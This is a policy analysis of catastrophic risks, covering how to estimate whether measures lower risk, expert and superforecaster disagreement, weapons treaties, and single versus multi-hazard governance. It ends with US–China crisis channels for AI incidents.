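| Independent audit | Yes for power plants | Yes: inspectors can check staff, stocks and equipment | Partly: auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises more easily than whether they are enough | Partly: auditors could check flights and materials but not all the effects |
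| Liability | Partly: owners can pay for small accidents | Poorly: investigators may not find the source | Partly: it suits small harms and some near misses | Poorly: victims could rarely prove that aerosols caused a particular drought |
| Insurance or pooled fund | Yes, up to a limit | Poorly: an advance charge suits laboratories with few assets better | Partly: there are few companies and little data | Poorly: losses could affect many countries at once |
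| Protected incident reporting | Yes for power plants; harder for secret military programmes | Yes: laboratories have similar accidents | Yes: developers have similar models and failures | Yes for trials, though there have been few |
| Crime of postericide | Poorly: nuclear-armed states can refuse to take part | Partly: it could reach reckless sponsors and scientists | Partly: it could reach executives, but recklessness is hard to prove | Poorly: leaders could claim that they were preventing a worse disaster |

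## Estimating whether a measure lowers catastrophic risk

A government choosing among licences, audits and insurance pools would like to know how much each one lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but usually nobody knows. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities based on evidence of their results, says it has no firm understanding of how extra funding for reducing catastrophic risk would affect that risk.

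### What a quiet record can show

Nobody can test an arms treaty by comparing the number of nuclear wars before and after it, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such records, called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A higher probability would have had less than a 5% chance of producing so long a quiet run. For 81 years without nuclear war, the rule gives:

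*3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7% per year*

This is a weak limit because the record doesn't rule out a constant risk of 3% a year, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within 23 years.

The record is even less useful for judging whether a measure lowered the risk. Suppose a treaty might have cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% at the higher risk and 67% at the lower one, so seeing 81 quiet years raises the odds of the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5. Using the rule of three to show that the risk was below 0.5% would take 600 quiet years. The rule also assumes a constant risk, although the danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years.

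Ordinary wars raise the same problem. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from luck.

Survivorship bias makes the record even less informative because, as Bostrom notes, nobody would be left to record an extinction. The bias is weaker for disasters that leave many survivors to record them.

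Extinction risk is easier to estimate for natural hazards than for technologies that are a few decades old, because the record is much longer. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to have distorted the result much.

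### Evidence from near misses, models and exercises

In a 2020 article in *Futures*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to quantify existential hazards. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and its value for communication and policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose, and that researchers often kept quoting numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

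#### Near misses and smaller disasters

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide more data. In 2008 the mathematician Martin Hellman used them to estimate the risk of nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, one of which did, for a rate of 2% a year. He then assumed a 10–50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this would lead to full-scale war:

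*0.02 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% per year*

Hellman later estimated the total risk at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. The whole range is compatible with the 81-year record.

Near misses can reveal a route to catastrophe and the barrier that blocked it, which suggests where to intervene. But they can't establish the last two numbers in the calculation, which are guesses and account for all of the 25-fold spread in the result. A fall in reported near misses is also ambiguous, because people may be acting more safely or just reporting less.

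Smaller disasters are good evidence about larger ones when the same process produces both. According to Willis and colleagues, an asteroid about 30 m across hits the Earth roughly once a century, one of 300 m every 100,000 years and one of 3,000 m every 10 million years. Astronomers can connect these figures because they can observe objects of many sizes. Epidemiologists can't extrapolate from natural flu to an engineered virus with the same confidence, because the virus's designer may have removed the features that usually limit an outbreak. Researchers can still use ordinary flu to test whether a ventilation system reduces infections.

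#### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For illustration, suppose an accidental nuclear launch requires a serious false alarm (one every two years), officers who fail to recognise it (1 in 100) and a leader who then orders a launch (1 in 10):

*0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05% per year*

A second sensor that detected nine out of ten false alarms would cut this to 0.005%, as long as it didn't share the first sensor's faults. Engineers can therefore estimate the benefit of a safeguard before any accident happens, but only for the failures they have thought to include.

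In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that fault trees are enough for AI catastrophes, which could arise from interactions among technical, economic and political events. Among other techniques, they recommend system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts ask how each control might fail to have its intended effect. Analysts can find missing safeguards this way, but the method doesn't produce a probability.

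#### Exercises and intermediate outcomes

In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. Both problems recurred in the Covid-19 pandemic a few months later. An exercise can expose failures cheaply, but it can't show how likely the disaster is, and officials still have to fix the failures.

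Planners can also measure intermediate outcomes, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders or the number of days needed to produce a vaccine. These figures change quickly enough to show whether a programme is working as intended, but an improvement in them may not mean that the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

A preparedness score can be useful overall but a poor guide to how a particular government will act. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries. A later analysis that adjusted for age and undercounted deaths found that higher-scoring countries had generally done better, although the United States remained an exception.

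### How far experts and forecasters disagree

When data are lacking, researchers ask people to estimate probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. In a forecasting tournament, organisers also score the answers to questions whose outcomes are known soon enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute held the largest tournament on these risks in 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Willis and colleagues reproduce the nuclear figures below, and the others come from the institute's report.

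| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert on the subject | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of 100 for extinction from an engineered pathogen. Months of argument did little to narrow their disagreement about AI.

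A good short-term record doesn't settle whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had resolved and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such questions and their views on long-term risk.

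Later surveys show similar gaps. In one from 2024, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%.

Conditional forecasts are more useful to someone choosing a measure. In 2025 the institute asked biology and security experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA screening and AI companies had strong safeguards. The experts expected these measures to cancel most of the added risk, but their answers are opinions about the policies' effect, not measurements of it. Most of them also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, when a model had already done so on the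 relevant test.

### The RAND assessment

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards and estimates the likelihood of each only "where feasible". The results are uneven.

| Hazard | Estimated likelihood | Expected change in risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | A super-eruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |
| Asteroid or comet impact | One with global effects about every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
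| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount |

Willis and colleagues chose not to build the assessment around probabilities for two reasons. The evidence is too thin for several hazards, and they doubt that asking experts would help much with a risk as new as AI. The six hazards also arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would obscure more information than it provided.

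The "storyline" approach asks the same questions about each hazard: how it could lead to disaster, what the consequences would be, what people could do and how good the evidence is. This separates the steps in a causal chain that are well understood from those that are not. In a nuclear war, for example, physicists know what a warhead does to a city, but nobody can calculate whether a leader will order its use.

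Single numbers are also easy to mishandle. The assessment lists Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01%, but his book puts it at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

A government can't avoid judgements about probability altogether, even though the case against a ranked list is convincing. If it spends more on tracking asteroids than on AI safety, it has implicitly compared the two, and that comparison is harder to criticise when the government doesn't state its probability estimates.

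### Comparing measures across several risks

A simple comparison shows how much the choice of measure can depend on uncertain numbers. The figures here are illustrative. Measure A cuts the risk of a catastrophic pandemic by 30%. Measure B cuts the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI by 10% each. If these risks are 1%, 1% and 2% over some period, the reductions are:

- A: 0.3 × 1% = 0.3 percentage points
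- B: 0.1 × (1% + 1% + 2%) = 0.4 percentage points

B is better, but if the risk from AI is only 0.2%, B lowers total risk by 0.22 percentage points and A is better. B is better when the nuclear and AI risks together are more than twice the pandemic risk.

The tournament forecasts make this less discouraging, because they show that experts and superforecasters can disagree by a factor of 100 about the size of a risk and still agree on which measure to choose. If the pandemic risk is the one from engineered pathogens, B is better than A on both groups' figures, for catastrophe and for extinction.

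The assumed effects matter more. If B cut each risk by 3% instead of 10%, A would be the better choice on three of those four sets of forecasts. Researchers have put a lot of effort into estimating how large the risks are, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the percentage by which most real measures would reduce them.

More research is worth doing when it could change the decision. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* page describes a 2017 paper by Anthony Barrett that applies this idea, called the value of information, to catastrophic risks. Suppose a planner thinks AI risks of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely. B then has an average benefit of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for A. If research first revealed the true figure, the planner would choose B in one case and A in the other, for an average benefit of 0.35 points. The research would therefore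 be worth 0.04 points, minus any benefit lost through the delay.

### Robust decision-making

Planners who can't settle on one set of probabilities can look for a measure that does acceptably well under many. Robert Lempert, who also worked on RAND's assessment, developed this method with colleagues there and called it robust decision-making. It has four steps:

1. List the possible measures and the assumptions that matter.
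2. Calculate how each measure performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those assumptions.
3. Find the conditions in which a promising measure fails.
4. Change the measure to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

Analysts often compare measures by regret, the difference between what a measure achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. In the example, if the AI risk is 2%, A has a regret of 0.1 percentage points because B would have achieved 0.4. If the AI risk is 0.2%, B has a regret of 0.08 percentage points. B's worst regret is slightly smaller, so a cautious planner might prefer B without deciding which AI estimate is right.

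RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. They tested the agency's long-term plan in 200 scenarios and found that it did badly mainly when the climate became much drier, imported water ran short and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see the case for preparing for that combination without having to agree on how likely it was.

The method still depends on someone choosing the range of assumptions, and one extreme scenario can change which measure has the smallest worst regret. Planners may also overlook a measure such as asteroid deflection, which is useless in most futures but vital in one. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend a portfolio that combines general measures, such as stronger civil defence, with specialised ones. The water agency also had good models of rainfall and demand, whereas nobody has the model that the second step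 would require for loss of control over an AI system.

### Remedies that create new risks

A measure can lower the risk it targets but raise another. For example, blocking one kind of attack may lead attackers to switch to a worse one. Missile defences could save cities, but a rival might fear that they were preparation for a first strike and put its own forces on higher alert. An estimate of a measure's benefit therefore has to subtract any risk it adds.

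Stratospheric aerosol injection is the best-studied case. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp described four ways in which it could contribute to a global catastrophe:

- It could cause unforeseen ecological damage. They thought a major disaster of this kind very unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.
- It could worsen other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an extreme solar storm.
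- It could put stress on farming and other critical systems, and tie them more closely together.
- It could create a latent risk of termination shock.

They were most worried about termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection suddenly stopped. Aerosols leave the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If a programme had been offsetting 1.5°C of warming and most of it returned within ten years, temperatures would rise by about 0.15°C a year, more than five times the recent rate.

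Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this was less likely than many people assumed. The particles take months to fall, so operators would have time to restart the flights. Several countries could keep spare aircraft, and almost every government would want the flights to resume. Their argument is strong for an interruption caused by an accident or a political dispute, but weaker for one caused by a war that destroyed airfields and factories in many countries at once.

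As a rough guide, the programme lowers the total risk only if:

*s + (t × h) < w*

Here *w* is the chance of a climate catastrophe without the programme, *s* the chance of a catastrophe while it is running, *t* the chance of a long interruption and *h* the chance that the interruption causes a catastrophe. Suppose that *w* is 5%, *s* is 2%, *t* is 10% and *h* is 20%. The total risk with aerosols is then 4%, so the programme lowers the risk. If *h* is 40%, the total is 6%, and the programme raises it.

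The value of *h* depends on how much warming the aerosols hide and why the flights stopped. Tang and Kemp therefore thought that a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk, but that relying heavily on aerosols would be unwise. They did not claim to know whether aerosol injection would be worse overall than warming.

Emergency powers can also do harm. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's severity. This correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that emergency powers would help before granting them to protect human survival.

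### The criticism in *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's methods have deeper faults. They call its most influential outlook the techno-utopian approach and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the belief that it is valuable to develop humans into something more capable. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people should aim for the greatest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist. Strong longtermism is the belief that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now.

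#### Narrow values

Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured any form of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these beliefs affect what counts as a risk. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

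One proposal is to study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable. Another is to give the public more say in which risks are acceptable. The first is sensible and would take researchers little effort. The second is harder to apply because a citizens' assembly can decide how much danger to accept but can't estimate the danger.

Defenders can reply that most work on prevention can be justified without the disputed values. If a measure cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected 800,000 people alive today. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values can agree on avoiding extinction.

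#### Expected value

Cremer and Kemp also object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that the future might hold 10⁵⁴ years of life, or about 10⁵² lifetimes. If that figure has just a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth:

*10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives*

On this reasoning, almost any speculative project that might slightly reduce existential risk would be better than saving everyone now alive. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, or even be sure whether the project would raise or lower it. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some test of plausibility before it receives serious resources.

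This is a good objection to using expected value in extreme cases, but not to using it in general. The comparison of measures A and B used expected value with probabilities of about 1% and equal stakes. A plausibility test would also need an arbitrary cut-off, and a strict one might have excluded nuclear weapons in the early 1930s.

#### Simple models of threats

Cremer and Kemp think researchers should ask how much each process adds to the overall risk, given the world's vulnerabilities and likely responses, but too often ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone. They also complain that speculative risks such as AI get priority over better-documented ones such as climate change because it is easier to tell a complete story about the speculative ones.

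The first point is consistent with much of the work on vulnerability and systemic risk. But a more complex model isn't necessarily more accurate. Every added connection between food, trade and war needs a separate estimate, and Cremer and Kemp don't show that complex assessments predict disasters better. A sparse record is also weak evidence that a risk is small, especially when the technology is changing quickly.

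Their last complaint is that researchers treat technological progress as unstoppable and so neglect bans and moratoriums. They cite as a counterexample the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. This was an easy case, since armies had gained little from the technology. The complaint also fits older work better than recent debate. Sandbrink and colleagues include delaying dangerous technologies in their method, and since 2023 many people concerned about AI risk have campaigned for a pause in AI development.

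## Governing risks one at a time or together

Food reserves, pandemic preparation and better relations between major powers can each lower several catastrophic risks. But most international institutions are responsible for a single hazard, so there may be no institution responsible for measures that reduce many risks at once.

### What existing institutions cover

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the institutions that deal with eight hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. Rhodes and Kemp did the research in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with these risks. They included networks of scientists, companies and campaign groups as well as treaties and UN agencies, because for some risks no other bodies do much. For each hazard, they recorded what these bodies cover, what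 they leave out and what needs attention. The map is representative rather than complete, and the sizes of the gaps are judgements.

| Risk | What institutions covered in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The spread, testing and number of weapons | Further disarmament, and preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Human, animal and plant health, and a ban on the weapons | Verification of the ban, and national capacity to contain outbreaks |
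| AI | Voluntary principles, and safety research by companies and academics | International law on highly capable AI |
| Climate engineering | A non-binding decision under the biodiversity convention | Binding rules on research or deployment |
| Asteroid impact | Detection, warning and plans for deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-eruption | Monitoring by networks of scientists | A responsible world body, and standard alert levels |

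The AI row has changed most since then, because the EU and several US states have passed AI laws. No treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The decision on climate engineering dates from 2010, when members of the biodiversity convention called for a halt to large projects until science could justify them. The United States, one of the countries most able to start such a project, is not a member of the convention.

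Larger risks don't necessarily receive more governance. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand years, yet asteroids get more attention. Prevention efforts differ because engineers may be able to deflect an asteroid but can't stop an eruption. This difference doesn't justify neglecting preparation for the long winter that either could cause.

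Institutions that cover a risk extensively can still achieve little. Climate change has some of the most extensive institutions among the risks mapped, but Rhodes and Kemp found that these institutions had not stopped dangerous warming. They rate the ozone treaties much more highly, partly because of the treaties' trade restrictions.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* cautiously proposes looking for policies that address several risks at once, improving the UN's ability to foresee catastrophes, and considering a UN-wide coordinating body if action on one risk might worsen another. Rhodes and Kemp think better general preparedness is an obvious priority, but find it harder to rank measures against individual risks. The Foundation's own 2026 report still covers the major risks one at a time.

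They also suggest "tail risk treaties", under which governments would act much faster once an agreed warning sign appeared. A warning alone isn't enough. During Covid-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. A tail risk treaty would therefore need duties that started automatically, which would give governments facing high costs a reason to dispute the warning sign.

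### Three weapons treaties compared

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have very different resources behind them.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 |
| Supporting body | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Implementation Support Unit |
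| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 | Four |
| Yearly budget | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for safeguards | Over €80 million | About $2 million |
| Verification | Accounting and inspections, mostly in states without nuclear weapons | Inspections of declared stockpiles and chemical plants | None |

The OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that its members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so its declaration was incomplete. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

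The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it doubted that inspections would detect cheating and feared that they would expose commercial secrets. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to verify the treaty with AI.

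More money would help the biological treaty, but wouldn't make it work just like the chemical one. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs tonnes, whereas a state could keep a pathogen sample in a vial and grow more when needed. Vaccine factories also use much of the same equipment as a biological weapons programme. A single inspectorate for all three kinds of weapon could share lawyers, transport and access rules, but it would still need three sets of specialists and methods.

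### Attempts to treat the risks together

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, is one of the few laws that address global catastrophic risks together. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks, write a strategy for keeping civilians alive in a catastrophe, and test that strategy in an exercise. It also called for expert estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe over the next 30 years.

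RAND published its assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment doesn't protect anyone by itself, so the Act's value depends mostly on the strategy and the exercise. In March 2025 an executive order gave states and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. These governments can store food and protect water supplies, but they can't negotiate arms control or watch for new pathogens abroad.

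#### The UK National Risk Register

Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, then score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. They have usually estimated likelihood over five years, or over two for deliberate attacks. The 2026 edition, like earlier ones, focuses on acute emergencies that would affect Britain.

This scoring suits emergency planners but hides differences among catastrophes. In recent editions the highest impact level has started at just over 1,000 British deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would be on the same level as one that killed 20 million. The lowest likelihood band has covered everything below 0.2%, so an event in that band that could end civilisation would score the same as one that would kill 2,000 people.

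Since 2025, the government has published a separate analysis of slower, chronic risks, including those from AI. Each risk in the register has a lead department, which is not true of most global lists. British planners also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of electricity.

#### The IRGC framework

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based organisation, published a general procedure for governing risks in 2005 and a revised guide in 2017. It has four main steps, with communication throughout:

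1. Pre-assessment: the people involved agree on what the problem is.
2. Appraisal: scientists estimate the possible harm, and social scientists study what worries the public.
3. Evaluation: decision-makers judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable if someone reduces it, or intolerable.
4. Management: they choose measures, carry them out and check the results.

The framework also distinguishes uncertainty, where evidence is missing, from ambiguity, where people interpret the same evidence differently or want different things. Climate engineering involves both. Better models could reduce the uncertainty about its effect on rainfall, but they couldn't settle which temperature the world should choose. The IRGC recommends wide public discussion for ambiguous risks.

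Any organisation can follow these steps for any hazard, but the framework assumes that somebody has the authority to carry out the last one. A national regulator has that authority over a chemical plant, but nobody has it over the stratosphere.

#### The United Nations

The UN's main agreement on disasters, the Sendai Framework, runs until 2030. Rhodes and Kemp found that it deals mostly with natural hazards too small to count as global catastrophes. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a better example of one measure that addresses several risks. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It covers these three technologies because terrorists might seek all of them, but it does not cover AI models.

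In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, agencies and companies together after any global shock. States discussed the idea in their Pact for the Future in 2024 but did not create a standing body. In December 2024 they set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and in August 2025 they set up a separate one on AI.

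### What policymakers think of the category

Researchers usually propose the institutions and officials have to run them. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, along with people from companies and civil society. The researchers started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, which helped them reach senior officials. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes:

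- Scepticism: people working on different technologies doubted that existing arrangements could cope, and several expected reform only after a disaster.
- Realism: they blamed rivalry between states, short budget cycles and a lack of time.
- Influence: they thought individual officials could still change policy, often through the choice of words.
- Governance outside government: many were most hopeful about scientists, funders, companies and professional standards.

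The interviewees disagreed about whether "global catastrophic risk" was a helpful label. One said it scared senior leaders and preferred to talk about "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped to use the term with a four-star general within a few years without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Even the word "preparedness" caused problems, because finance ministries had no standard definition of it and couldn't tell what they would be paying for.

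Nathan and Hyams think the widespread scepticism is a reason to treat governance of these risks as a single problem with common obstacles. Their argument is only partly convincing. A common office could put catastrophic risks on the agenda if they get too little attention because busy officials overlook them, but it would face the same obstacles if the cause is rivalry between states or pressure to spend money before the next election. Nathan and Hyams draw a similar distinction, and several of their interviewees distrusted new systems designed from the top down.

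With only 16 participants, the study is too small to show how common these views are. It also predates recent US and European AI laws, which may have made the subject sound less far-fetched.

### The case for one body and the case for several

Supporters of a common body can point to shared causes, such as hostility between major powers, which no single-hazard agency has the job of reducing. They can also point to gaps between mandates. If an AI model helped someone design a pathogen, AI regulators, health agencies and arms control officials might each assume that another was dealing with it. Supporters can also argue that a common body would let different fields share expertise. The OPCW has a scientific advisory board, which a unit of four people could hardly run, and a common body could advise on both chemistry and biology.

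Supporters of separate regimes reply that specialists understand a hazard better than generalists, and that states can agree faster on a narrow subject. A treaty that covers everything may have to impose few demands to attract enough members. Separate regimes also have no single point of failure. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 but stayed in the IAEA and the OPCW. If one organisation had handled disease, nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons, the US withdrawal could have damaged work on all three.

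A powerful common body would also face a legitimacy problem, because states have consented to inspections for particular purposes but not to a general authority over dangerous technology. Bostrom's proposal for stronger global governance would need that wider consent. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed similar arguments about AI and warned that a badly designed central institution could be worse than a fragmented system, since states might be stuck with it for decades.

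Separate bodies can cooperate without merging. The World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the Food and Agriculture Organization run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people, while keeping their own staff and members. This closes a gap between their areas of responsibility at low cost, but it depends on all three agreeing about what needs attention.

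### Crisis communication as a test

A communication channel built to manage the risks of one technology can also serve another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct link the following year. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, originally to exchange notices about missile launches. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers' link for cyber incidents as well.

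The United States and China announced in September that they would add a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it AI.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced AI models before release. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

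AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent after the talks, the two presidents agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would change very little if an officer approving a machine's recommendation within seconds counted as human involvement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

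The incident channel is also limited in practice because a government can pass on only what it knows, and American AI companies still report many incidents voluntarily, if at all.

The general arguments apply unevenly to channels like these.

| Argument | What it means for crisis communication | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Distrust makes any unexplained event more dangerous, so one channel could help with many | Well, if both sides answer |
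| Gaps between mandates | Officials may not know whether a satellite failed by accident, through hacking or because of an AI agent | Well: one duty office could take every call |
| Shared expertise | Secure lines, interpreters and night staff can serve several hazards | Well |
| Specialist knowledge | An officer trained on missiles can't judge a strange outbreak | Partly: the duty office could call in specialists |
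| Speed | A missile can arrive in 30 minutes, while an epidemic spreads over weeks | Well: nuclear warnings need a line that nothing else can block |
| No single point of failure | A government might close the only line in protest | Partly: it might close several at once |
| Legitimacy | A link between two states leaves out others at risk | Well for pandemics, less well for a false alarm between two nuclear powers |

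China has closed several lines at once. After the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including military talks and cooperation on climate change. Suppose that a political rupture closes every channel in 10% of crises, and that each channel also has an independent 10% chance of a technical failure. The chance of having no working channel is:

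- with one channel: *1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%*
- with three channels: *0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 10%*

Adding channels removes nearly all the technical risk but does not reduce the political risk. The best arrangement for this intervention is probably a shared duty office with specialists on call, plus a protected line for nuclear warnings. Governments should still report outbreaks to the WHO, because every country needs to know about them.

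Crisis channels help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Operators on the Washington–Moscow link have long exchanged test messages every hour, so they at least know someone is at the other end. A US–China channel on AI that carried routine notices, such as warnings about newly discovered security flaws, could get officials from both countries into a similar habit of regular contact before a crisis.
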